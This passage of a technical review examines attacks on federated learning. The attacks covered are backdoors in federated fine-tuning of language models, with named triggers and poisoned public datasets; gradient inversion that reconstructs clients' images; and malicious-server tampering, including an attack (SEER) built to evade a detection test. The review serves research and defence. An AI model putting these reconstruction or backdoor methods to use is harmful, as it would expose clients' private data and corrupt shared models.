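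The retest also can't show which change weakened the attacks. Chen and colleagues attribute the weakening partly to random participation, but as they describe the set-up, attackers were selected at random in both conditions. The conditions differed only in data, devices and connections, which all changed together. Chance may also have affected the results. With one malicious client among 100, the last 50 rounds of a 500-round run would include that client only about five times.

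Two other choices make the attacks look stronger than they would be in a large, well-run system. The experiments used only 100 clients, so even the smallest malicious share was 100 times Shejwalkar and colleagues' limit for model poisoning. The server also had no defence, which Chen and colleagues justify by pointing out that few federated learning platforms offer one against poisoning. But 12 of the 14 platforms they list support differential privacy, which normally includes clipping.

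The ban on scaling weakens model replacement by removing the step that makes it work, so the attack's poor results are unsurprising. Chen and colleagues argue that a careful attacker would avoid scaling because it damages ordinary accuracy. The MNIST result in the 2025 benchmark fits that argument, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw no such damage in their tests. When the server has no defence, a real attacker could still choose to scale.

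The evidence is also more limited than the list of attacks and datasets suggests. Chen and colleagues tested only four of the six backdoor attacks on text and tables, and they don't report the exact triggers or the share of each malicious client's data that was poisoned. TFLlib also includes attacks that lower accuracy, but the paper omits those results as incomplete, so its conclusion about poisoning in general is based only on backdoor attacks.

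### Backdoors in federated language models

Organisations can also use federated learning to fine-tune a large language model, which means training it further for a particular purpose. *FedGraph* (2026) still describes backdoors in this setting as underexplored. The experiments so far mostly concern corrupted data, and some assume that every client is honest.

Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, consider an attacker who plants poisoned examples in public or crowd-sourced datasets, which clients download and train on without knowing they are poisoned. The researchers fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter language models, Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, to answer general-knowledge questions. Ten clients trained small add-on components for 100 rounds. The trigger was either an ordinary word, "Firstly", or a meaningless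 string such as "tq".

When 10% of every client's data was poisoned, the backdoor's success rate was between 93% and nearly 100%. With 2% poisoned, it was still above 70%. When only one client had poisoned 10% of its data, the success rate stayed below 1%, but with four such clients it exceeded 60%. *ProtegoFed* (2026) likewise found that backdoor behaviour began at about 2% poisoned data and became pronounced at about 10%.

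How poisoned data is distributed across clients seems to matter as well as the amount. Poisoning 10% of the data on each of four clients, or 4% of the total, did no more harm than poisoning 2% of the total spread across all ten. This is probably because, when every client has some poisoned examples, all the updates push the model in the same direction and no clean updates counteract them.

Zhao and colleagues' results are more encouraging than their claim that existing defences are fundamentally ineffective against this threat. Krum and FreqFed, which looks for unusual frequency patterns in updates, kept the attack's success rate close to zero as long as fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data. They failed when most clients did, because they rely on a clean majority. Most clients could have poisoned data if a group of companies all used the same contaminated public dataset, but this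 is less likely if each company trains only on its own records.

The server can also plant a backdoor. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) describes a malicious server that uses clients' updates to reconstruct text resembling their data, then trains the model on this text to insert advertisements into its answers. A few more training steps on clean data gradually suppressed the backdoor, so a client can partly protect itself by fine-tuning the final model before using it.

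Zhao and colleagues and *ProtegoFed* both divided IID data among only ten clients. This setup resembles a small group of companies more than a network of phones, and even then the data would usually differ more from one company to the next.

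## Experiments on reconstructing images from honest training updates

An honest-but-curious server can threaten clients' privacy through gradient inversion without corrupting the model. This attack works well on small pictures and simple networks but has mostly failed against modern image models. However, attacks published in autumn 2026 overcame two of the main obstacles, many local steps and large batches, under certain conditions.

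### Guessing an image and correcting the guess

The server starts with an image of random noise. It runs the image through the model it sent to the client, computes the resulting gradient and compares it with the client's gradient. It then adjusts every pixel slightly to make the two gradients more alike, and repeats the cycle thousands of times. The client can't notice any of this. The server doesn't have to finish the attack during training, because it can store the update and run the attack later.

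Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, use the standard objective. If g* is the client's gradient and g(x) is the gradient for a guessed image x, the server looks for

x̂ = argmin_x [1 − ⟨g(x), g*⟩ / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g*‖)] + λ TV(x)

The part in square brackets is the cosine distance between the two gradients, which is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. TV(x), the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is low for smooth images and high for noisy ones. The constant λ sets the weight given to smoothness.

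Suppose an image has two pixels, with values 0.9 and 0.3. The model multiplies each pixel by a weight, currently 1, and adds the results. The correct output is 1, and the error is half the squared difference between the output and 1. The gradient for each weight is the output minus 1, multiplied by the pixel value. The true image gives an output of 1.2 and a gradient of (0.18, 0.06). A first guess of (0.2, 0.7) gives a gradient of (−0.02, −0.07), at a cosine distance of 1.56 from the true gradient. A later guess of (0.8, 0.4) gives (0.16, 0.08), at a distance of 0.01.

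The attack can fail even in this tiny example. The guess (0.8, 0.4) is smoother than the true image, so if λ is above about 0.05, the server will choose the guess instead. And (1.2, 0.4), a brighter version of the true image, gives a gradient in the same direction as the true image does, so the cosine distance is the same for both.

### From single pictures to batches

Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han introduced the method in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019). They searched for the image and its label at the same time. Their public code attacked LeNet, a small early image classifier.

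In 2020, Bo Zhao, Konda Reddy Mopuri and Hakan Bilen showed that the server can read the label directly from the gradient. A classifier computes a score for each class c and turns the scores into probabilities p_c. As Zhu, Huang and Xie (2024), in *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy*, derive, the gradient of the error with respect to a score is

p_c − y_c

where y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. Only the correct class has a negative value. If the probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and the third class is correct, the values are 0.2, 0.5 and −0.7. Later methods estimate the labels of a whole batch, and are fairly reliable as long as no two images in the batch share a class.

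Also in 2020, Jonas Geiping and colleagues introduced the cosine distance and the smoothness term. They used these to reconstruct larger images from ResNets, which are deep networks with "skip connections" that add a layer's input to its output.

Hongxu Yin and colleagues (2021) moved on to batches with the help of batch normalisation. A batch normalisation layer subtracts the batch's mean from each channel of its input and divides by the standard deviation. It also keeps running averages of these statistics, which clients may send along with their updates. The attacker can then penalise any guess whose statistics don't match:

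Σ_l ( ‖μ_l(x) − μ_l^ref‖ + ‖σ_l²(x) − (σ_l^ref)²‖ )

Here μ_l(x) and σ_l²(x) are the means and variances that the guess produces in layer l, and "ref" marks the values the attacker tries to match.

In *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues (2021) pointed out that the strongest attacks of the time implicitly assumed that the attacker knew the batch's exact statistics and its labels. The attacks were considerably weaker without this information.

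### What the attacker has to know

The ranking of such assumptions by Du and colleagues has six levels:

| Level | What the attack requires | How easily a server can get it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model, the update, the image size and the number of examples | Every server has it |
| 1 | General regularities, such as neighbouring pixels being similar | Freely available |
| 2 | The distribution of the client's data, to train an image generator | Sometimes possible to approximate with public data |
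| 3 | The client's learning rate, number of epochs and batch size | Typically unavailable |
| 4 | Batch normalisation statistics | Clients need not send them |
| 5 | Tampering with the model or protocol | Only a malicious server would do it |

Of the listed papers that consider only an honest-but-curious server, 13 need something from levels 2 to 4. The placement of level 3 is debatable, however, because the company that runs the server usually also writes the training software and so knows the learning rate and batch size it chose.

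### What makes reconstruction harder

Du and colleagues then varied the conditions one at a time. They mostly measured success by LPIPS, which compares two images by the features that a trained network detects in them. Identical images score 0, and they consider anything above 0.1 unrecognisable. The table shows the results of a search over pixels, with the smoothness term, when the client took several steps on the same batch.

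| Local steps | CIFAR-10, 4 images | CIFAR-100, 8 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.123 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.150 | 0.117 |
| 8 | 0.252 | 0.227 |

By this standard, the attack failed on CIFAR-10 after only two steps. Splitting the data into mini-batches had a similar effect. With ten mini-batches, LPIPS on CIFAR-10 was about 0.14 whether or not the attacker knew the batch size. But every batch contained four images, so adding batches also gave the attacker more images to recover, and the test can't separate the effect of more batches from that of more images.

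Du and colleagues prove that if the images in a batch contain more numbers in total than the model has parameters, some other batch gives the same gradient, and the attacker cannot know which is real. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so the limit for ResNet-18, with about 11 million parameters, is about 73 such images. In practice, the attacks failed well before this limit, and worked well on ResNet-18 only with images smaller than 64 × 64 pixels and batches of fewer than 30.

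However, averages can hide individual victims. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, Du and colleagues counted how many images the attacker recovered well enough to breach privacy. The pixel search recovered 67% of the images in batches of 5 but only 4% in batches of 20. Yet the most vulnerable image in a batch of 20 still leaked 47.5% of the time. When the attacker used an image generator, the most vulnerable image leaked 8.75% of the time even in batches of 100. Du and colleagues nevertheless take these results as support for using the average.

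The reconstructions also tend to lose the details that matter most for privacy. In one example, the attacker recovered the outline of a clock but not the time it showed. In others, the attacker recovered the background but not the text or numbers in front of it.

The model's stage of training also matters. Du and colleagues trained nine networks for 100 rounds, attacked them in every round, and found that the attack worked only early in training. They measured image quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is −10 log₁₀ of the mean squared pixel error when brightness runs from 0 to 1. At 20 decibels (dB), the typical pixel is off by a tenth of the full range, and at 10 dB by almost a third. For one network, VGG-11, PSNR stayed below 10 dB after about 15 rounds. Du and colleagues' explanation is that the map from images to gradients becomes less smooth as the model learns, so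 the attacker's search is more likely to get stuck.

Design choices unrelated to privacy can also determine how well an attack reconstructs images. In a small convolutional network, shrinking the filters from 3 × 3 pixels to a single pixel made the reconstruction worse, raising LPIPS from 0.004 to 0.151, while removing the layers that keep only the largest value in each patch lowered it from 0.004 to 0.000. In two ResNets, cutting any skip connection made the reconstruction much worse.

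One of these tests shows that an attack can fail even when the gradient contains enough information to reconstruct the image. When Du and colleagues matched the full gradient of GoogLeNet, an older image classifier, the attack clearly failed, with an LPIPS of 0.205. When they matched the gradient of only one block, with about 2% of the parameters, LPIPS fell to 0.088. The full gradient included the information used in the second attack, but the first attack didn't make good use of it.

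### Attacks on many local steps

Zhu, Huang and Xie reached a similarly reassuring conclusion after testing nine attacks under conditions they consider realistic. None could effectively recover clients' data when the clients took several local steps, and the most successful attack required extra layers in the model. But Zhu and colleagues did not test the attack best suited to this setting.

Dimitrov, Balunović and colleagues (2022) designed that attack specifically for FedAvg in *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging*. The server generates candidate images, simulates the client's entire local training on them, and compares the resulting model with the one the client returned. It then backpropagates the difference through all the simulated steps to adjust the images.

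The client shuffles its images in every epoch, so the server can't tell which image was in which batch. The attack therefore keeps a separate copy of every image for each epoch. It makes the epochs agree on a property that doesn't depend on the order of the images, such as their average. At the end, it matches up the copies of each image and averages them, which removes much of the noise.

In Dimitrov and colleagues' tests, each client had 50 images. They counted an image as recovered if its PSNR was above 20 dB for FEMNIST or 19 dB for CIFAR-100. The table shows the percentage of images recovered, first when the server knew how many images of each class the client had, and then when it had to estimate those counts.

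| Local training | Steps | FEMNIST, known | FEMNIST, estimated | CIFAR-100, known | CIFAR-100, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 epoch, batches of 5 | 10 | 42.3% | 37.2% | 9.1% | 5.0% |
| 10 epochs, batches of 10 | 50 | 63.8% | 55.0% | 62.7% | 54.3% |
| 10 epochs, batches of 5 | 100 | 65.5% | 48.5% | 58.8% | 46.0% |
| 10 epochs, batches of 1 | 500 | 49.5% | 21.4% | 12.2% | 6.7% |

An older method that treats the whole update as one gradient recovered only 8.3% of the FEMNIST images and 0.4% of the CIFAR-100 images after 100 steps with known labels. Local steps therefore defeat simple attacks but protect much less against a server that simulates those steps. Training for more epochs even helped the attacker, probably because the client used each image several times.

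The attack needs level 3 information, but it still works when some of that information is wrong. When the server assumed the wrong number of epochs and the wrong batch size, the share of FEMNIST images it recovered in one test fell from 63% to between 51% and 56%. The server also recovered 30% of the images from the average of four clients' updates, so secure aggregation among a few organisations may not be enough to protect their data.

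The main weakness of the evidence is that the model was an untrained network with only four trainable layers. Its vulnerability fell quickly once training began. When the server had the labels, it recovered 65.5% of the FEMNIST images in the first round but 38.4% in the eleventh.

In a newer approach, the server avoids the compute-intensive simulation by guessing the path that the model's parameters took during local training. Ghosh and Bhattacharya (2026), in *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*, fit a curved path, compute the gradient that the guessed images produce at seven points along it, and compare a weighted average of these gradients with the client's update. The server adjusts the path and the images together.

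| Test | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 100 steps | 26.5 dB | 0.149 |
| CIFAR-100, 250 steps | 23.2 dB | 0.248 |
| FEMNIST, 100 steps | 25.3 dB | 0.048 |
| FEMNIST, 250 steps | 24.4 dB | 0.061 |

The method of Geiping and colleagues reached only 12.3 dB on CIFAR-100 after 250 steps. The new attack's average PSNR on CIFAR-100 is well above the threshold of Dimitrov and colleagues, but its LPIPS is on the "unrecognisable" side of the threshold of Du and colleagues. On FEMNIST, it passes both tests. Ten local steps are therefore no longer a good reason to consider a client safe, at least with small images and a small network. Ghosh and Bhattacharya attacked only networks with two convolutional and two fully connected layers.

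### Rounding, pruning and noise

Clients often compress their updates to save bandwidth, which also removes information an attacker could use. Quantisation rounds each number to one of a few levels, and sparsification (or pruning) sets all but the largest numbers to zero. Du and colleagues found that rounding to two bits stopped the strongest attacks in their main comparison on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-100, and reduced accuracy by at most 5%. Clipping hardly helped, and limiting an update's norm cannot affect an attack that uses only its direction.

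Their conclusion that even trivial processing can "easily defend" against the most powerful attacks is too strong. They were willing to accept an accuracy loss of up to 30%, which few developers would. They also tested an attack designed for compressed gradients. Against sparsification on Swin, a more modern network, it reached an LPIPS of 0.091 on CIFAR-100, which is a successful reconstruction by their own standard.

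Dimitrov and colleagues found a similar trade-off. On FEMNIST, random noise that cut the recovery rate from 65.5% to 17.2% also lowered the model's accuracy from 70.1% to 66.1%. Randomly deleting half of the gradient's entries lowered accuracy slightly less but left 27.6% of the images recoverable.

In *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, Ren and Zhang (2026) try to improve the trade-off between privacy and accuracy by adding noise only at right angles to the true gradient, so the update still contains the full step that reduces the model's error. They report a better balance than existing defences on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and chest X-rays. However, their safety condition concerns images that reproduce the altered gradient exactly. An attacker who knows about the noise might do better by looking for a smoother image that fits approximately.

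### Why the order of layers can decide the outcome

Valadi and colleagues tested whether gradient inversion works on the image models that companies would actually use. A Swedish regulator raised the risk of such attacks when it reviewed a hospital project, so the answer matters in practice. The researchers gave the attacker nearly every advantage, including known labels, a single local step and, in most tests, a batch of one image.

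How well an attack can reconstruct images depends heavily on whether the client's model is in training mode or inference mode. A batch normalisation layer uses the mean and variance of the current batch in training mode, and fixed values stored earlier in inference mode. Suppose a channel contains the values 1, 3 and 5. Subtracting their mean leaves −2, 0 and 2. A brighter image with the values 2, 4 and 6 would also give −2, 0 and 2, so the layer's output no longer shows the difference. With a stored mean of 3, the brighter image would give −1, 1 and 3.

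Clients normally train with batch normalization in training mode, where every pixel affects the statistics used to normalize its whole channel. The gradient therefore depends on the image in a more complicated way than in inference mode, where the layer only multiplies and adds fixed numbers. Inference mode makes the attacker's search easier, and some attack papers use it. *NL-SME* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2025), for example, assumes it in its attack on many local steps.

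To make sure that a failure wouldn't just reflect a weak attack, Valadi and colleagues first improved the attack for training mode. Earlier attackers matched the running averages that the client sent back, but by default these are nine parts the server's own old value and one part the client's. The server can undo the mixing:

μ_exact = 10 μ_new − 9 μ_old

If the server sent a mean of 2.0 and got back 2.1, the client's batch mean was 10 × 2.1 − 9 × 2.0 = 3.0.

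The experiment tested this attack on two versions of ResNet-18 with the same depth and width, using batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images. In the "pre-activation" version, each unit normalises its input, sets negative values to zero and then applies a convolution. In the original "post-activation" version, the convolution comes first. The attacker recovered recognisable content from the pre-activation version but nothing meaningful from the post-activation version. When clients trained in inference mode, the post-activation version became vulnerable too.

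### Testing whether the gradient points to the image

A failed attack could mean that the gradient contains too little information or that the attacker's search got stuck. Valadi and colleagues devised a feasibility probe to help tell these apart. It requires the true image, so it is a tool for evaluators, not for attackers. The probe moves in a straight line from random noise x₀ to the true image x*:

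x(α) = (1 − α) x₀ + α x*

At regular points along the line, it measures how much a small step towards the true image improves the match between the gradients, and compares this with ten random steps of the same length. The non-specificity rate ν is the share of cases in which the best random step improves the match more than the step towards the true image, averaged over the first nine tenths of the line.

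If ν is close to 0, the objective consistently favours the true image. If the true direction were no better than a random one, each of the eleven directions would be equally likely to win, and ν would be about 10/11, or 0.91. The probe takes about 4,000 gradient computations, while a single attack takes around 10,000, each of which requires more computation.

Valadi and colleagues used the probe and the full attack on three object detectors, which mark where objects appear in an image.

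| Detector | ν in training mode | ν in inference mode | Reconstruction in inference mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8-nano | 0.97 | 0.00 | Faint but visible structure |
| RetinaNet | 0.88 | 0.68 | None |
| DETR | 0.91 | 0.91 | None |

In training mode, the attack failed against all three models, even with a batch of one. The rates are close to chance, so an attacker starting from noise has almost no useful information. For RetinaNet, the inference-mode result is more relevant because developers usually fine-tune it with fixed normalisation values. DETR's two modes are identical because it also uses fixed normalisation values in part of the network and a different kind of normalisation in the rest.

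The attack on YOLOv8-nano in inference mode nearly produced a false negative. The objective changed by only about one part in ten billion along the entire line from noise to the image. The attack returned a uniform image in ordinary single-precision arithmetic, and the leak was visible only in double precision.

### Modern classifiers at full size

Valadi and colleagues ran the remaining tests on five classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at 224 × 224 pixels. They attacked each classifier 30 times, again with a batch of one image. Only Swin-T, a transformer that analyses the image in small windows, gave a partial reconstruction with recognisable structure. ConvNeXt-T and SwinV2-T showed traces of colour, while MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16 gave little more than noise. Adding a second image to the batch reduced the Swin-T result to noise as well.

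The difference between the two Swin models may again be due to the position of the normalisation step, which SwinV2 moved to the end of each block. But SwinV2 differs in other ways, and architecture isn't the only factor. When Valadi and colleagues adapted both models to the tiny images of CIFAR-10, the attacker could reconstruct the images accurately from either. An attack's success on a CIFAR version of a model is therefore weak evidence that it would work on the full-size version.

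Similarity scores would have been a poor guide to these results. Valadi and colleagues measured structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. Swin-T scored 0.387 and ConvNeXt-T 0.343, although only the Swin-T image contained anything recognisable. A guess can also raise its SSIM by having roughly the right colours. On ResNet-18, the improved attack scored 0.041 on the version that revealed nothing, while the older attack scored 0.030 on the vulnerable version. The researchers therefore also judged the images by eye, which is sensible but subjective.

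They conclude that this kind of attack is unlikely to work against modern image models in their usual configurations. The evidence supports this for the models they tested, but the sample is small, with only one image per setting. For the ImageNet tests, they picked the image that was most vulnerable of five candidates on Swin-T, so another image might have leaked more from the other four models.

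The probe can't close this gap. On CIFAR-10, ν was low for ViT-B/16 (0.09) and ConvNeXt-T (0.01), indicating no problem for the attack, yet the attack failed on both. At full ImageNet size, ν was 0 for every model, including those that resisted the attack, because the random steps were too weak to compete. A high ν is good evidence that this attack will fail, but it doesn't rule out attacks that use other information.

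These results are especially risky for hospitals to rely on. Valadi and colleagues note that medical imaging often uses small convolutional networks, low resolution and pre-activation designs, which all resemble the configurations that leaked.

### Image generators and exact solutions

Valadi and colleagues also left out attackers who have learned what typical images look like. Such an attacker can train an image generator on public pictures, then search for a short input code whose generated image produces a gradient that matches the observed one. The code contains far fewer numbers than the image, so the search is much narrower. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) takes this approach against vision transformers that clients fine-tune by training only small add-on matrices. An earlier attack, GradViT, reconstructed 224 × 224 images from vision transformers, guided by the stored statistics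 of another trained network.

A generator can make a reconstruction look better without revealing more about the client. To test how much a good starting point helps, Valadi and colleagues began some CIFAR-10 attacks from the true image with noise added. For the resistant models, the result was only about as good as the starting point, which suggests that most of the content came from there and little from the gradient. Du and colleagues likewise found that generators did badly on images unlike those they had learned from, such as cartoons of guitars. But a hospital's X-rays closely resemble public X-rays, so the exclusion of generators is a serious limitation in that case.

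Other recent attacks combine the search with algebra. In a fully connected layer, the gradient of the weights is a linear combination of the layer's inputs, which narrows down what those inputs can be. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, add this information to the usual objective. They find that the attacker doesn't need to know the batch size, because a moderate overestimate is usually harmless and can improve the images.

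In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) solve for the images directly instead of searching for them, using a technique borrowed from codes that restore lost data. From a single round of FedSGD, a server that only observes an honestly trained network recovered 94% to 100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128. The recovered images are exact, and the attacker can verify each one without having the original.

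This means that a large batch is no protection by itself. The result is consistent with the finding that a second image makes a search fail on Swin-T, because direct solutions generally exploit particular structures, such as a wide fully connected layer, that many modern image models don't have at the front. The attack applies to one exact gradient, whereas Ghosh and Bhattacharya's attack handles hundreds of local steps but has worked only on tiny images and small networks. Neither has been tested on a client that trains a modern image model for many steps.

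## Experiments in which the server tampers with the model

A malicious server can choose the model's parameters so that training copies individual examples into the client's update. It can then extract them with simple arithmetic, without having to search for an image that fits the client's gradient. Such attacks have recovered images from batches of hundreds or thousands. Researchers disagree mainly about whether clients would notice the tampering.

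### Why a layer can reveal its input

The attacks exploit a property of fully connected layers. A neuron i in such a layer multiplies its input x by weights w_i and adds a bias b_i, which gives y_i = w_i · x + b_i. If g_i is the gradient of the error with respect to y_i, then

∂ℓ/∂w_i = g_i x and ∂ℓ/∂b_i = g_i

Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient therefore gives x exactly. If this is the model's first layer, x is the client's own example.

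Suppose example A is (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) and its g_i is 0.5. The weight gradient is (0.10, 0.45, 0.20) and the bias gradient is 0.5, so dividing the first by the second returns A. If the batch also contains example B, (0.6, 0.5, 1.0), with a g_i of 1.5, then B's gradients are (0.90, 0.75, 1.50) and 1.5. The server receives only the totals, (1.00, 1.20, 1.70) and 2.0, and dividing them gives (0.50, 0.60, 0.85), which is one quarter A and three quarters B. Averaging the gradients instead of summing them would give the same result, because it halves both totals.

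Many networks follow this layer with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero, so an example that makes y_i negative adds nothing to that neuron's gradient. If B is the only example in the batch that activates the neuron, the server recovers B exactly, however large the batch is.

### Isolating single images in a large batch

Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021), in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, showed that this sometimes happens by accident, and that a server can make it happen much more often. In their "trap weights", half of each neuron's weights are negative, and the other half are the same numbers made positive and multiplied by a factor s slightly below 1. The negative half usually outweighs the positive half, so few images activate any given neuron. Each neuron has its weights in a different random order, so different images activate different neurons.

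The table shows the share of images recovered exactly from batches of 100, with 1,000 neurons.

| Dataset | Ordinary random weights | Trap weights |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6% | 54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 26% | 54% |
| ImageNet | 22% | 46% |

The attack is sensitive to s. On ImageNet, the best value was 0.99, while the attack recovered only 1% of the images with 0.97 and about 5% with 0.995. But the server can often tune s on similar public data. The value tuned on ImageNet was also the best for Open Images, another collection of photographs.

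In a convolutional network, the server must also turn the earlier layers into pass-through filters, which copy the image unchanged to the fully connected layer. Local training soon spoils these filters. On ImageNet, the distance between the original and extracted images rose from 0.001 after one local epoch to 139 after two. A network with only fully connected layers doesn't need these filters. When clients held five batches of ten CIFAR-10 images, the attack on such a network recovered 58% of the images after one epoch and 62% after five.

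Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *Robbing the Fed*, instead insert an extra layer at the front of the model. All its neurons measure the same quantity, such as an image's average brightness, but each has a different threshold. A and B have average values of 0.5 and 0.7, so a neuron with a threshold of 0.4 responds to both and one with a threshold of 0.6 responds only to B. Subtracting the second neuron's gradients from the first's leaves (0.10, 0.45, 0.20) and 0.5, which reveals A. For neighbouring thresholds i and i + 1, the general formula is

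x = (∂ℓ/∂w_i − ∂ℓ/∂w_{i+1}) / (∂ℓ/∂b_i − ∂ℓ/∂b_{i+1})

It works for any image that is the only one between the two thresholds. The server also gives all these neurons identical connections to the next layer, so that the contributions of brighter images cancel.

If the thresholds create k equally likely bins, an image in a batch of n is alone in its bin with probability (1 − 1/k)^(n−1). With 128 bins and 64 images, this is 61%. In a test with these numbers on ImageNet, Fowl and colleagues recovered 66% of the images well enough to identify them, and 80% when the neurons measured a wave pattern instead of brightness. The results can exceed 61% because a blend of two images is sometimes recognisable. An older attack that searches for matching images identified 6%.

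A server that wants one image needs only two bins, one of them very narrow. Fowl and colleagues recovered a single photograph of a minibus from a batch of 16,384 images this way, after increasing the number of model parameters by only about 1%. They estimate that the attack succeeds once in four batches. That estimate is too low, because their formula treats every way of distributing images among the bins as equally likely. Wang and Li (2025) calculate in *Hear No Evil* that the chance is about 37% if the images are independent.

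Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *Fishing for User Data in Large-Batch Federated Learning via Gradient Magnification*, change only the model's parameters, not its architecture. The server makes the model less confident about one class, so images of that class produce large gradients. It then singles out a feature within the class until one image dominates the batch's gradient, and reconstructs that image by ordinary gradient inversion. The batch can be any size. However, Zhao, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *LOKI*, note that the attack recovers one image at a time, needs several rounds and doesn't always succeed. A phone may not take part in enough rounds for the attack to work.

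### Getting around secure aggregation

Secure aggregation makes trap weights less effective because it mixes many more images together. When Boenisch and colleagues averaged the gradients of 20 MNIST batches, the share of images they recovered fell from 54% to 2%. The inserted layer is less affected, at least with FedSGD. Ten clients with 100 images each look the same to the server as one client with 1,000, so the server only needs more bins. It recovers the images without learning which clients they came from.

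A malicious server can also send each client a different model. In an attack by Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2022), every client except the target receives a model whose neurons never activate. Those clients' updates are zero, so the sum of all the updates is the target's own update.

The LOKI attack extends this idea to many clients at once. It inserts a module in which each client has its own set of convolutional filters, with the other clients' filters set to zero. Each client's images then affect a different block of the next layer's weights. If A and B belonged to different clients, the sum of their weight gradients would be (0.10, 0.45, 0.20, 0.90, 0.75, 1.50). Secure aggregation adds the updates correctly, but they don't overlap, so each half of the sum is a scaled copy of one client's example.

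Zhao and colleagues tested the attack with 100 clients, each training on 64 CIFAR-100 images under FedAvg. From the summed updates of a single round, they recovered 5,290 of the 6,400 images (83%) and could tell which client each came from. Across three datasets, the rate was 76% to 86%, compared with less than 1% for earlier attacks. Clients could expose this attack by comparing fingerprints of the models they received, but they would need a communication channel that the server doesn't control.

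### Fewer requirements in 2026

Inserted layers are easy to notice. *ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids them by using the fully connected layer that standard image classifiers already have near the end. Dividing that layer's gradients reveals only its input h, which the earlier layers have computed from the image, so the server has to work backwards from h to the image.

This is feasible because photographs are sparse. If one describes a photograph as a sum of wave patterns, as JPEG compression does, most of the coefficients are close to zero. Let α be the coefficients, Ψ the matrix that turns them into an image, W and b the weights and biases of the first layer, and μ a constant that approximates the effect of the ReLU. The server solves

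α̂ = argmin_α ‖α‖₁ + ‖h − μ(WΨα + b)‖₂

The first term favours images with few large coefficients, and the second favours images that would produce h. To make this work, the server gives the first convolutional layer random weights and turns any later convolutional layers into pass-through filters. It uses graded thresholds, as Fowl and colleagues do, to separate the images in a batch.

With 256 ImageNet images per batch, ARES achieved an average PSNR of 41.6 dB, compared with 14.9 dB for the attack by Fowl and colleagues without its inserted layer. Such averages overstate an attack's success because PSNR has no upper limit, so a few perfect copies can outweigh many failures. ARES also worked with secure aggregation when Gong and colleagues combined it with LOKI's separate filters, though with only 10 clients.

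ARES still requires a server that can set every weight and bias. It also needs a fully connected layer with a ReLU (or something the server can make behave like one), normalised inputs and sparse data. Gong and colleagues tested it only on four-layer networks and left defences designed against it to future work.

The verifiable attack by Diana and colleagues lets the server tell a real record from a blend of several, which earlier attackers often couldn't do, especially with a table of numbers. The server again gives many neurons the same weights but different thresholds, which cut the space of possible records into slices. In the next round it divides each slice that contains records more finely, and it changes the later layers so that each record's gradient has a different scale.

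If a slice contains only A, its gradient keeps the same direction from one round to the next, and might go from (0.10, 0.45, 0.20) to (0.20, 0.90, 0.40). If the slice still contains both A and B, their proportions in the gradient change, so its direction changes too, for example from (1.00, 1.20, 1.70) to (0.80, 1.40, 1.40). The server can therefore confirm that it has isolated a record without seeing the original.

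In a test on US census data, the attack recovered all 2,048 of a client's records in 11 rounds and verified them in the twelfth, with no false records. An earlier attack needed 20 rounds even with its most favourable setting. After four rounds, it had produced nearly 1,000 correct records but also about 430 false ones, and the attacker couldn't tell which were false.

Diana and colleagues assume a fully connected ReLU network, known limits on each feature, and clients that don't check the parameters. In the main experiments, the client also computes one gradient on all its data in every round. The attack needs a dozen rounds from the same client, which makes it impractical against most phones but not against hospitals.

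### Would a client notice?

Most of these attacks leave obvious traces, which supports Du and colleagues' objection that clients could notice the tampering. The inserted layer, ARES and the verifiable attack all use neurons with identical weights. Pass-through filters have one large number surrounded by zeros, and Wen and colleagues set much of the last layer to zero.

Wang and Li make the most detailed case that clients can defend themselves. They argue that common software rejects or ignores an inserted layer if the client's own copy of the model doesn't have it. A client can also look for pass-through filters by comparing each filter's largest number with the sum of the others. But this check is applied to the first convolutional layer, where ARES uses random weights, so a client would have to inspect the later layers as well.

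Another test, from *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2023), looks for one example that dominates the gradient. If G_j is the length of example j's gradient in a given layer, the test computes

max_j G_j / (Σ_j G_j − max_j G_j)

and takes the highest value over the layers. Lengths of 8, 1 and 1 give 8/2 = 4, and Wang and Li treat anything above 1 as suspicious. The attack by Wen and colleagues raised the score from 0.03 to infinity. But the test missed the inserted layer, which leaks many images at once and doesn't need any of them to dominate.

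*Hiding in Plain Sight* also introduced SEER, an attack that evades this test. The server trains the malicious model together with a secret decoder, so there are no handmade patterns to find. Wang and Li explain that SEER relies on batch normalisation, which makes each image's gradient depend on the rest of the batch. The server can then target an image by a property that normally only one image in the batch has, such as being the darkest. SEER can extract an image from a batch of 512.

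Wang and Li argue that SEER is impractical because many modern models don't use batch normalisation and because several local training steps would overwrite the server's changes. Both points are plausible, but Wang and Li report no experiment with SEER to test them. They also say that, without batch normalisation, the chance of isolating an image cannot exceed 37%. That would still be a serious leak if it applied to every batch.

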